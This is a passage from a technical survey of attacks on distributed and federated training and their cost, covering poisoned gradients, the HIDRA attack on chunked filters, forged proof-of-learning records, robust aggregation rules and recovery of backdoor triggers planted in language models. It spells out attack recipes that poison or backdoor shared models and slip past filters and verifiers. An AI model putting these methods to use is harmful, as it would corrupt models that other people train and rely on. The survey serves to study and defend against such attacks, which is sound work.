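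The full construction gives each input its own signing key and includes the matching verification key in the input. Garg and colleagues store the verification key in an error-correcting code, so the attacker can substitute another valid key only by altering a large part of the input. In a variant where the classifier must always give an answer, its error rate is almost zero against polynomial-time attackers and about one half against ones with unlimited computation. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that any such gap implies that some problems in NP are hard on average, not only in the worst case.

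Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their task is artificial and leave open whether the idea can help with practical problems such as image classification. The idea also does not transfer directly to false updates. A signature protects an input because the attacker does not hold the key, but a malicious worker has its own valid key, so its signature proves who sent the update and not how the worker computed it.

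### No bound for neural networks

There appears to be no published lower bound on the computation needed to craft a harmful and plausible update for a neural network. The closest figure is the amount of computation one particular attack uses. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) studies a scheme in which a trainer records intermediate versions of a model as evidence of having trained it, and shows how to forge such a record. The forger computes 31 gradients for every k steps in the forged record. The honest trainer computed 78,000 gradients. With k = 100, forging a record of the same length takes about 24,000, or 31% as many.

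The measured results were less favourable, because k batches of data did not fit in memory together. This suggests that some of the forger's gradients were computed on far more data than an honest one. If so, counting gradients understates the attack's computation. Even an accurate count would give only an upper bound on the computation needed to forge a training history, which is a different task from harming a shared model.

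Theorists have proved lower bounds on the defender's work. In *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025), a server gives copies of each task to several workers and can recompute disputed tasks itself. The paper constructs an attack that forces any protocol to recompute at least a certain number of tasks.

Theorists still usually assume that the adversary has unlimited computation. For example, *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (2026) assumes the adversary fully knows the inputs, the function and the encoding, and limits only the number of corrupted workers and the range of their outputs.

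A useful bound would have to be much more precise than NP-hardness, which separates polynomial time from everything slower but does not separate C from 1,000 C.

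## Updates that must come from real training data

Most of the attacks described so far need little computation because the attacker can send any vector. A server can prevent this by accepting only data-realisable updates, which are those that some admissible training data would produce under the prescribed computation. It might collect the data and compute the gradients itself, or check each worker's computation by re-execution, trusted hardware or cryptographic proof. The attacker then has to find admissible data whose gradient causes the intended harm.

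There may be no training data that produce the gradient the attacker wants. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each limited to the valid range of pixel values. A network with 1.6 million parameters has a gradient entry for each one, so an attacker would need more than 500 images just to have as many numbers to adjust. Even if suitable data exist, finding them usually takes a search, and the attacker has to compute at least one gradient to evaluate each candidate. The attacker can still use arithmetic on other workers' updates to choose a target gradient, but the search takes most of the computation.

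### Convex models

For some simple models, the restriction takes away none of the attacker's power. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, where each user n trains a model θₙ on its own data Dₙ and a penalty keeps that model close to a shared global model ρ. Training minimises

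Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + λ · Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

where Lₙ measures how badly θₙ fits the user's data. In each round, a user sends the gradient of its penalty with respect to ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θₙ).

The theorem concerns an attacker who wants the global model to end up at a chosen target. Suppose the attacker can get it there with false gradients that settle down to a fixed vector g. Then some dataset would bring the global model as close to the target as the attacker likes, even if the attacker computes everything honestly from that data. The converse also holds. The theorem assumes that

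- every user's loss is convex, so that it has no poor local minimum in which training could get stuck
- the learning rate is constant
- any user who supplies enough data labelled by some model will recover that model, whatever the other users do.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. To turn a false gradient g into data, the attacker first finds the local model that would produce g when the global model is at the target. By the gradient formula, this local model is the target minus g/2λ. The attacker then uses it to label many random inputs, and honest training on the labeled data recovers the local model.

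The theorem guarantees that a dataset exists but puts no limit on its size or on the work of finding it, because Farhadkhani and colleagues deliberately left computational complexity out of their definitions. In linear regression the work is trivial. An example with input q and answer a has the gradient (θ·q − a)·q, so an attacker who wants the gradient w can set

q = w and a = θ·w − 1

and a single example produces exactly w. To outweigh N users, the input has to grow in proportion to N and the answer in proportion to N², so a simple check for outliers might catch it. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the attack over roughly N² examples of ordinary size.

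Farhadkhani and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier of MNIST digits trained by ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted every 0 labelled as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. It generated random images, moved them close to the boundary where its own model assigned the labels equal probability, and labelled them with that model. Images near the boundary give the most information about its position, and 2,000 of them were enough to relabel the digits almost completely. Some had pixel values outside the valid range, and the attack needed far more images when it was restricted to valid ones.

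Deep networks do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so the parameters cannot be uniquely determined from any amount of data. The theory does apply when only the last layer is trained, provided the attacker can generate inputs that the earlier layers turn into the required vectors.

### Searching for harmful images

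In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied full neural networks using gradient inversion, a method that privacy researchers developed to reconstruct private training data from its gradients. In a privacy attack, real data produced the gradient, so a solution certainly exists. But there may be no data that produces a given malicious gradient, so the attacker looks for data whose gradient is the closest match it can find.

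The attacker knows the current model and the aggregation rule. It does not see the honest workers' data but has other data of the same kind. In every round, it takes these steps:

1. Compute gradients on its own data, and from them a malicious target gradient. The most effective target was ALIE's, μ − z·σ, with z chosen to move the aggregate as far as possible.
2. Compute the gradient of a set of candidate images and measure its squared distance from the target.
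3. Work out how each pixel affects that distance, and adjust the pixels to reduce it.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range, and repeat from step 2.
5. Submit the images as training data.

Step 3 has to differentiate through a gradient, which takes more work than computing the gradient alone. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* counts three gradient computations for one adjustment of this type. If the attacker submits as many images as an honest worker trains on, and makes K adjustments, the search takes about

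3K · C

per round, plus the gradients in step 1. The attacker has to repeat it every round because the model changes. With K = 100, that comes to about 300 C. If poisoned images make up only 1% of the batch, the same K takes about three times the computation that all the honest images need together. In a 2024 version of the paper, Bouaziz and colleagues gave no figure for K, but they described the search as computationally intense and said it had prevented them from testing larger models and datasets.

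Unlike ALIE, this search would not become negligible for a large language model. Each adjustment requires processing the training data again, so the computation grows in proportion to C. At 500,000 tokens per update, a search that takes 300 C would need about ten million times as much computation as ALIE. Text would also be harder to adjust than images, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount.

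Bouaziz and colleagues tested the attack on a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. With SGD and plain averaging, poisoning 1% of the images to imitate ALIE's target made training diverge in three of four runs. Poisoning the same share to imitate a reversed gradient slowed training only slightly. When MultiKrum was set to tolerate 10% of attackers, poisoning 5% of the images to imitate ALIE's target reduced accuracy drastically, and MultiKrum accepted 91% of the poisoned images.

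The attack was much weaker when the server used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The table gives the network's best accuracy with Adam and plain averaging, both when the attacker sent ALIE's target directly and when it had to submit images.

| Malicious share | False gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
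| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

An attacker who could send false gradients needed only a 1% share to reduce the network to random guessing. When the attacker had to supply images instead, even a 20% share lowered accuracy by only 5 points, although the network took 22 passes over the data, instead of 4, to reach its best accuracy. The image attack was also weaker when the images had to stay close to genuine ones. A small vision transformer, another type of image classifier, was vulnerable too, but the attacker needed a larger share of the data and did less damage.

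Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, because people who poison datasets rarely see the model at every step or get to replace their data each time. A worker in federated learning, however, receives the current model every round and may also be able to change its data. A server could prevent workers from changing their data by making them commit to a dataset before training starts. An attacker would then have to choose images that do harm throughout training, without knowing in advance what the model's parameters will be at each step.

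### Changing only the labels

The search disappears if the attacker can change only labels and the model is simple enough. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied logistic regression with two classes, 0 and 1. For N examples with features uᵢ and labels yᵢ, the gradient is

(1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · uᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's predicted probability that example i belongs to class 1. Each label affects the gradient separately, through the term −yᵢ·uᵢ. To oppose the honest gradient g, the attacker computes ⟨g, uᵢ⟩ for each of its examples and prefers label 1 where the result is positive and 0 where it is negative. If it may flip only some labels, it flips those with the largest effect. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that a greedy choice of this kind is optimal at each step.

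To choose the labels, the attacker computes one inner product per example, which takes about two operations per feature. An honest gradient takes about four, two for the prediction and two for adding up the result. Choosing the labels therefore takes about half as much computation as an honest gradient on the same examples, provided the attacker already knows g, as El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume. An attacker who had to estimate g from its own data would need about C of computation to do so.

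This is consistent with the NP-hardness result of Gupta and colleagues, whose attacker flips labels only once and must control the finished classifier's behavior. The greedy attacker chooses its flips again at every step and only makes the current gradient as harmful as possible.

In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's image-classification experiments, flipping 0.1% of the labels at each step reduced accuracy by about 6%, and flipping 25% reduced it to the level of random guessing. For a given number of flips, the attacker did more harm when it could choose them from a larger share of the data. The server used plain averaging, so the results do not show how effective the attack would be against a robust aggregation rule.

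### Choosing among genuine examples

An attacker can damage a model without altering any data. In *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024), malicious workers choose which of their own correctly labelled examples to train on, and in what order. Federated workers are supposed to draw examples at random, but servers rarely check that they do.

After N local steps of size γ, starting from a model x₀, the worker's model is approximately

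x₀ − γ · Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ + γ² · Σⱼ Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇ℓⱼ is the gradient on batch j at x₀ and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives on that batch. The order of the batches affects only the last term, which is small when γ is small. The choice of examples affects the larger term before it. The experiments fit this picture. On CIFAR-10, an older attack that only reorders data lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while BadSampler lowered it by 18 to 19.

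BadSampler's simpler version uses a separate small network to score how difficult each example is, then trains on the hardest ones. If there are N batches of B examples, each example has m features and s stands for the computation per example, Liu and colleagues give the complexity as

O(N · log κ) + O(m · N · B · s)

where κ sets the size of the pool of hard examples. Sorting accounts for the first term, which is negligible, and scoring for the second. Scoring every example once takes one pass over the worker's data. In the experiments, honest workers made five passes, so scoring would add at most about a fifth of C, even if the scoring network were as large as the model being trained. It was smaller than some of them.

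A more elaborate version uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to decide how difficult the examples should be. This adds

O((n₁ + n₂) · N · B · s) + O(n₂ · u)

where n₁ is the number of random trials, n₂ the number of learning steps and u the cost of one such step. Every trial or learning step takes about as much work as another pass over the data, so a few dozen of them could take several times C. The extra computation achieved little. On CIFAR-10, the elaborate version left a small network with 39.8% accuracy, the simple one with 40.9%, and no attack with 59.1%. For a larger network, the simple version did slightly more damage.

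At most 10% of the 100 workers were malicious, so these are large effects for an attack that uses only genuine data. FLTrust, the defence that compares updates with one computed from the server's own data, still lost 9 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier while still fitting its current training data. That explanation is doubtful for the small network, because its accuracy on the training data also fell, from 64% to 49% or less, and the attack seems to have made training worse in general.

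### How much harm the restriction removes

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) compared the most harm the two types of attacker can do with unlimited computation. They note that the equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues does not cover servers that use robust aggregation rules. Their results concern uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. An unstable model may do well on its training data and badly on new data.

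They analysed a rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f updates that agree best with one another. For convex losses, f workers with poisoned data add instability of the order

f / (n − f)

while f Byzantine workers can add at least the order of

√(f / (n − 2f))

provided that they make up at least a third of all workers. With 7 attackers among 20 workers, the two expressions come to 0.54 and 1.08. With 9 attackers, they are 0.82 and 2.12. Constant factors aside, forcing the attackers to use real data therefore removes half of the added instability in the first case and three fifths in the second. The six attackers in the running example are just under a third of the workers, and for smaller shares like this it is still an open question whether the gap is more than a constant factor. In a simulation of a one-parameter problem with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that a tailored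 Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven.

Byzantine workers gain their advantage in two ways. They can send values that no training data would produce, which lets them get an entire group of honest workers excluded from the average. They can also watch the honest updates and change their behaviour when a single honest example changes. In this analysis, a worker with poisoned data must choose its dataset before training begins and keep it, so the theorem does not bound the harm from an attacker who chooses new images every round, as in the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues.

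Boudou and colleagues also explain why restricting attackers to poisoned data makes no comparable difference to how well the model fits the honest workers' training data. In the worst case, poisoned data can distort the direction of each training step as badly as arbitrary vectors can, and existing guarantees for robust training are already the best possible against both.

Under plain averaging, a single Byzantine worker can move the average anywhere, but data poisoning is more limited. Lu, Kamath and Yu found that for several popular types of model, poisoning can bring the parameters to certain targets only if the poisoned share of the data exceeds an easily computed threshold. Below that threshold, the attacker can't reach those targets however long they search.

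### Forged training records

In proof-of-learning, the record-keeping scheme mentioned earlier, the trainer saves the model every k steps, along with a list of the data used and signatures of that data. To check a k-step segment, the verifier loads the model saved at its start, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next saved model. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a tolerance δ of the saved model. To save work, it usually checks only the segments in which the model changed most.

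*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* describes a forger who has the finished model but did not train it. In one failed approach, the forger trains briefly from a new starting point, then searches for data that would take the model to the finished one in a single step. After about as much computing time as honest training, the mismatch on CIFAR-10 was still about eight times as large as in an honest record.

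The successful forgeries avoid the problem. The forger picks a starting model as close as possible to the finished one and places the saved models along a straight line between them, each less than δ from the next. The forger then adjusts the training images until their gradients are almost zero. When the verifier repeats the steps, the model hardly moves, so it stays within δ of the next saved model.

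The 31 gradients counted earlier are one for trying the original images and three for each of ten adjustments. The faster version of the forgery needs them once per segment of k steps, and the slower version needs them at every step. Forging therefore takes fewer gradients than the 78,000 of honest training as long as the record has no more than about 2,500 segments in the faster version, or 2,500 steps in the slower one. With k = 100, the faster version should have taken less time than honest training for up to about 250,000 steps, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only up to 6,000, at which point each forged step took as long as 13 honest ones.

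A verifier who required all 78,000 steps would therefore have made this forgery slower than training. The same requirement would have helped little on a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection, where forging was faster than training up to 18,000 steps and the honest record had 20,200.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get the search for a single large step to work either. They attribute this to the difference in size between an image, which has 3,072 numbers, and an update, which has 270,000. They also found that the near-zero method depends on a loose tolerance. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the method stopped working when they made both k and δ ten times smaller. The verifier should be the one to choose k.

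Fang and colleagues then designed attacks that work with any setting of the scheme. These attacks need only a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones, partly because they do not differentiate through gradients. The researchers also found that because the verifier checks only the largest movements, a forger can control which segments it checks.

Researchers have suggested several repairs:

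- The verifier can save models more often and set a tighter tolerance.
- It can tighten the tolerance late in training, when honest runs are easier to reproduce. A forger could respond by placing its later models closer together.
- It can compare the direction of each step as well as its size.
- It can make the trainer commit to a dataset in advance.

Fang and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep networks train. No theory yet predicts how much hardware noise will change the results of an honest training run, so the verifier cannot know the right tolerance. It is also unknown whether having the finished model makes it easier to produce a valid record.

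The forgeries directly demonstrate free riding, since they let a worker claim work it did not do. They also show that an attacker could use the tolerance, δ, to send harmful updates. In one of the CIFAR-100 experiments, δ was a tenth of the distance between two separately trained models, so ten segments at that tolerance could in principle move a model that whole distance in any direction. The attacker would not need to forge the training. It could train honestly, using compute C, and add a harmful shift of up to δ to each saved model with a few operations per parameter.

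Attempts to find data that actually produce a chosen harmful update failed, so the forgeries do not show that an attacker can do this. Bouaziz and colleagues succeeded at an easier goal. Their images only had to push the model in a damaging direction, not reproduce a particular vector within a tolerance. A worker that trained on such images would have a valid record, because it would have done the computation it claimed.

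## What it costs the server to filter updates

Re-running a worker's training takes computation on the scale of C. Filtering finished updates takes far less, because it needs no pass over the training data.

The median and the trimmed mean process n values for each of d parameters, so their running time grows as n·d, apart from a logarithmic factor for sorting. Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes time on the order of n²·(d + log n), according to *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018). Bulyan's running time also grows as n²·d, because it can compute the distances once and reuse them in every round of selection. In *MixTailor*, Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) timed several rules with 12 workers on a T4, an older Nvidia chip. The table shows these times beside a count of operations for 20 updates.

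| Rule | Running time grows as | Operations per parameter, 20 updates | Measured time, 12 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | n·d | 20 | 0.06 ms (honest updates only) |
| Median | n·d | about 90 | 0.15 ms |
| Krum | n²·d | about 570 | 2.2 ms |
| Bulyan | n²·d | about 700 | 6.7 ms |

The server and the attacker therefore do similar amounts of arithmetic. The median takes about as many operations as ALIE, and Krum takes about a third as many as Min-Max. When each worker processes 500,000 tokens per update, Krum on 20 updates takes 0.02% of C. In the earlier example of 1,000 phones, computing pairwise distances takes 21 C, which is still only 2% of the phones' total computation.

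### Why stronger filters were slow

The median, the trimmed mean and similar rules take little computation, but their guarantees weaken as models grow. Their worst-case error is on the order of √(εd)·σ, where ε is the share of false updates, d is the number of parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction in which they vary most. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) calls such rules weak. A strong rule keeps the error on the order of √ε·σ, regardless of d.

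Most strong rules work by repeated filtering:

1. Find the direction in which the received updates vary most.
2. Stop and average the updates if the variance in that direction is below a threshold ξ, set at a few times the honest variance.
3. Otherwise remove the updates that lie furthest out in that direction, or give them less weight, and return to step 1.

The false updates can shift the average far only if they push it in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. If the variance is low in every direction, the remaining false updates can do little harm.

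The first step, finding the direction, is the slow one. For d parameters, the standard method builds a table with d² entries showing how each pair varies together, then needs on the order of d³ operations to find the direction. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. At that rate, a million parameters would take almost five years, and the filter may have to repeat the step for every false update. Other strong rules need even more computation. One requires an optimisation program that existing software cannot solve in reasonable time beyond about ten dimensions, and the Tukey median, a many-dimensional version of the ordinary median, is NP-hard to compute.

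### HIDRA

Practical versions of the strong filters avoided this by splitting each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filtering each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits the split. In each chunk, the attacker computes the honest mean μ and sends

v = μ − b · μ/‖μ‖, with b = √((ξ − σ²) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²))

where σ now refers to the chunk. This b is about the largest distance that keeps the chunk's variance below the threshold, so the filter removes nothing. With a fifth of the workers malicious and ξ = √20·σ², the value used in the experiments, b is about 4.5σ and the chunk's average moves by about 0.9σ.

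That error is modest for one chunk and consistent with the strong guarantee. But the squares of the chunks' errors add up, so the total error over c chunks is about 0.9σ·√c, or 37σ for a network with 1.7 million parameters. Since c is proportional to d, the total error is again of the order √(εd), and the practical filters lose the advantage that justified their extra computation.

Choudhary and colleagues trained networks of 320,000 parameters on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 100 rounds, and one of 1.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 400 rounds. They used 100 workers with similar data, 20 of them malicious. Each honest worker made five passes over its images before sending an update. The defenses were two strong filters, Filtering and No-Regret, but No-Regret was too slow for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy lost under Filtering, in percentage points.

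| Dataset | Attacker sees all updates | Attacker sees only its own workers' updates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 |

HIDRA lowered accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, while older attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setting. HIDRA also worked with fewer attackers. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 74 points with only 5% of the workers malicious.

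HIDRA needs only a few operations per parameter beyond computing the mean. With 80 honest updates, the total is about 84 operations per parameter. An honest worker on MNIST needed at least 18,000, so HIDRA took less than 0.5% of the honest worker's computation, C. Its false updates are identical and lie just inside the threshold, so a filter designed to detect them could do so easily. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that HIDRA is not stealthy.

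The researchers also came across a way to slow the server without harming the model. An older attack on the trimmed mean failed completely against the strong filters, but the filters removed its false updates one at a time and repeated the slow step for each. Training became so slow that the researchers stopped it after 20 rounds. The slowdown may depend on the implementation, because a later study with the same attack and number of workers found Filtering no slower than usual.

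Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental. They proved that, for a certain family of inputs, anyone with a fast strong rule could use it to find the direction of greatest variance with little extra work. But the theorem shows only that strong aggregation is as hard as finding that direction, which they note approximate methods can do in about n²·d operations. The direction is always a combination of the n updates, so a server can compute it from the inner products between pairs of updates, without the d² table. For 100 workers, that takes about 10,000 operations per parameter, slightly less than Krum. Splitting the updates was therefore not worthwhile for servers with a few hundred workers.

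### A near-linear strong filter

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) describes a faster filter, RandEigen, whose running time grows as n·d, ignoring logarithmic factors. RandEigen first multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which compresses it to about 100·ln d numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates. It then looks for the direction in which the compressed updates vary most and removes each update with a probability that rises with its distance from the mean in that direction. Finally, it averages the remaining updates in their original, uncompressed form.

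RandEigen has no fixed variance threshold. It stops when the largest variance hardly changes from one pass to the next, or when it reaches a limit on passes or removals. An attacker using HIDRA therefore has no known threshold to keep malicious updates under, and no chunks in which to accumulate errors.

Lee and colleagues compared it with the chunked version of Filtering. In the attacks, a fifth of the workers were malicious. The image networks had about 260,000 parameters and were trained with 100 workers.

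| | RandEigen | Chunked Filtering | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round, MNIST, no attack | 2.5 s | 37.7 s | under 0.01 s |
| Accuracy, MNIST, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, MNIST, HIDRA | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST, HIDRA | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |

RandEigen was 15 times faster than chunked Filtering but at least 200 times slower than averaging. In a test with 20 workers and BERT, a language model of about 134 million parameters, RandEigen kept 92.7% accuracy under HIDRA, while Filtering fell to 43.7%. Lee and colleagues report under two seconds per round for this test. That looks too short, because BERT is 500 times larger than the image network and had a fifth as many workers, so each round should take about 100 times as long.

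The logarithmic factor is large in practice. For the image network, each update shrinks to about 1,250 numbers, and compressing it takes about 2,500 operations per parameter. With 100 workers, the total is 250,000 operations per parameter, 25 times as many as computing the inner products between pairs. RandEigen would need fewer operations than the pairwise method only with more than about 2,500 workers. For a language model with 72 billion parameters, 20 workers and 500,000 tokens per update, it would still take only about 3% of C. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) found that random compression also consistently shortened aggregation for other rules, while accuracy followed that of the uncompressed versions.

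The proven guarantee is much weaker than the experiments suggest. For ε up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues bound the expected error by

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ

This expression does not contain d, but it equals 116σ at ε = 1/12 and rises to 903σ at ε = 0.01, even though fewer attackers should do less harm. In their experiments, the filter worked with up to a third of the workers malicious, but they did not test an attack designed for RandEigen. Their claim to have the first strong rule with near-linear running time is also questionable, since Choudhary and colleagues cite an earlier one, though that one needs extra information about the attack.

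Strong filters also need many workers. In the running example, the 14 honest updates have noise of length 1,000, and in a million dimensions these noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. Each one creates its own direction with a variance of about 50,000, while the variance along the line between the false and honest updates is only about 34,000. A filter that searches for the greatest variance would therefore find the honest noise first. With 1,000 workers and the same share of attackers, the false updates would stand out, because the attack would produce a variance of about 19,000, compared with about 1,050 in any direction from the honest noise.

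In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) used RandEigen on language models of up to 410 million parameters, and still had to split large layers. The server was the adversary and used the filter to discard updates from workers who had trained on watermarked text. The filter caught at least 90% of these updates, but about half of the updates it discarded came from ordinary workers. With nine watermarking workers among 30, the server discarded roughly eight of the 21 ordinary updates in each round, which had taken about 8 C of computation to produce. The final models were hardly worse, with a loss at most 0.34% higher.

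### The extra gradients honest workers must compute

False workers can also make training longer, even when the server's own arithmetic is trivial. Alistarh and colleagues calculated by how much for convex losses, where all workers draw from the same data and compute one gradient per round. To come within a of the lowest possible loss, their algorithm needs about

T = 1/a + 1/(n·a²) + ε²/a²

rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The first two terms are the same as in ordinary SGD, and the third is the price of tolerating attackers.

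Suppose a = 0.01, and 20 of 100 workers are malicious. The terms are 100, 100 and 400, so training takes 600 rounds instead of 200. The 80 honest workers compute 32,000 extra gradients in total, while the attackers can use as little as a few operations per parameter in each round.

No algorithm can avoid the third term. An honest worker's average gradient over T rounds differs from the true average by about 1/√T by chance, so a malicious worker can bias its average by that much and still look honest. If a share ε of the workers do this in the same direction, they shift the overall average by ε/√T. To bring that shift below a given size a, the server must run for at least ε²/a² rounds. Alistarh and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, which holds no matter how much computation the server has.

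The attackers also limit the benefit of adding workers. The second term shrinks as n grows but the third doesn't, so going beyond about 1/ε² workers adds little speed. That is 100 workers if a tenth are malicious, and 25 if a fifth are.

The server reaches this bound by tracking each worker's average over the whole run and excluding workers whose averages drift too far. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues consider such records impractical in large systems. Taking a median in each round instead is less efficient in theory. In Alistarh and colleagues' comparison, the second term is d times larger in the guarantee for Yin and colleagues' median method. These figures do not carry over directly to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

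### Choosing the rule at random

A server may be able to make attacks harder to design without using a better aggregation rule. MixTailor, by Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, keeps a pool of M rules and picks one at random each round, after the updates arrive. The attacker may know the pool and all the honest updates, but not which rule the server will pick. Krum and the median are vulnerable to reversed gradients of different sizes, so the attacker has to guess which size to send.

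This works if enough of the rules withstand the attack. Suppose the attack defeats q of them. Let β be the least inner product with the true gradient that the other rules guarantee, and let H be the worst that a defeated rule can do in the opposite direction. The average step still goes downhill if

(M − q)·β > q·H

The server can tolerate the defeat of just under half of the rules if H equals β, but less than a tenth if H is nine times β.

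Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also claim that the attacker must do at least as much computation as it would take in total to design a separate attack on each rule. They argue that an attacker who did less would fail to break at least one rule. This does not follow, because a single vector may defeat several rules at once, as the −0.2 vector does with Krum, MultiKrum and the median. The pool needs rules with different weaknesses, and having many rules does not ensure that.

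The MixTailor experiments used 12 workers, two of them malicious, and a pool of 64 aggregation rules from four families. On MNIST, under attacks of fixed size, MixTailor's accuracy was within 1% of that from averaging only the honest updates. A more adaptive attacker picked one rule from the pool at random in each round, tried four sizes of reversed gradient on it and sent the most damaging. Against this attacker, MixTailor reached about 92% accuracy, compared with 85% to 87% for the median, 83% to 85% for Krum and almost 98% for the honest average.

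That attacker was deliberately limited to keep its computation similar to that of attacks on a single rule. Testing all four sizes against all 64 rules would take 256 runs, or about 1.3 seconds per round at MixTailor's average of 5 milliseconds per run, which a determined attacker could easily manage. The randomness also slows the server, since 5 milliseconds is more than twice Krum's time and over 30 times the median's.

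### Reconstructing a planted trigger

These filters act on updates during training. If a backdoor gets through, the defender may have to work out which inputs activate it. Blocking known triggers is not enough when the attacker can generate new ones, so the defender needs the trigger test, the rule that decides whether an input activates the backdoor. The attacker might have a large advantage here, as in cryptography, where the holder of a secret key can produce signatures that nobody else can forge.

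*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that data poisoning cannot create this advantage. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger test by training on m examples labelled according to that test. The finished model distinguishes triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the test from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the test with the same accuracy, using at most about one more training run like the attacker's. The attacker also cannot use poisoning to plant a test that is too hard to learn from examples.

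The theorem assumes that

- the trigger test influences training only through the labels, and the training inputs come from the same distribution as those on which the backdoor must work
- the defender can inspect the model's weights and everything the model receives as input, and knows the training procedure
- the defender already has enough examples correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers.

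Kaneko tried the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as triggers. In one version, the test was whether the number in a secret position was large. After 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 86% to 94% and the defender's was 85% to 93%. In the other version, the test combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The models memorised most of their training examples, but on new sequences both attacker and defender stayed at chance, about 50%.

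Finding the labelled examples may be the harder part. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings, and the backdoor responded only when an input contained all of them. Given correct labels, the defender needed about one to three times as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then used an existing tool to search for likely triggers and labelled them by the model's response. This worked as well as having correct labels for one or two strings, but needed more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

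The theorem does not cover a worker that can send any vector. Other researchers have built cryptographic trigger tests into a model's weights. A defender who can see every weight still may not be able to recover the test. Under plain averaging, a full-knowledge attacker could install such weights in a single round. A server that accepts only updates computed from real data prevents this, but the attacker could still choose training inputs to fit its secret key, a case that Kaneko's proof also does not cover.

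## Checking strangers' work in open training networks

An open training network accepts updates from anyone with suitable hardware, so its organisers cannot rely on knowing who the workers are. Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. At least 70 participants helped train the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. False updates evidently did not ruin Covenant-72B, although MMLU would not reveal a backdoor.

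In every round, a worker trained for 20 minutes on text the network assigned to it, using the required eight B200 chips (about 2.7 chip-hours), and then compressed the resulting update. It kept the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries, rounded each to two bits and recorded its position in another 12. This shrank an update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. The worker stored what it left out and carried most of it over into its next update.

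### How Gauntlet scores an update

A system called Gauntlet decided whose updates counted and how much each worker earned. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe it and an earlier run in which it oversaw the training of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A program called the validator takes an update Δ and measures the loss on a small sample of text D before and after applying it:

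score = L(x, D) − L(x − β·Δ, D)

The step β is smaller than the one used in training, because large steps made the scores erratic. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score. Scores still vary greatly between rounds, so the validator ranks only updates from the same round. It uses these rankings to update a long-term rating for each worker, much like a chess rating.

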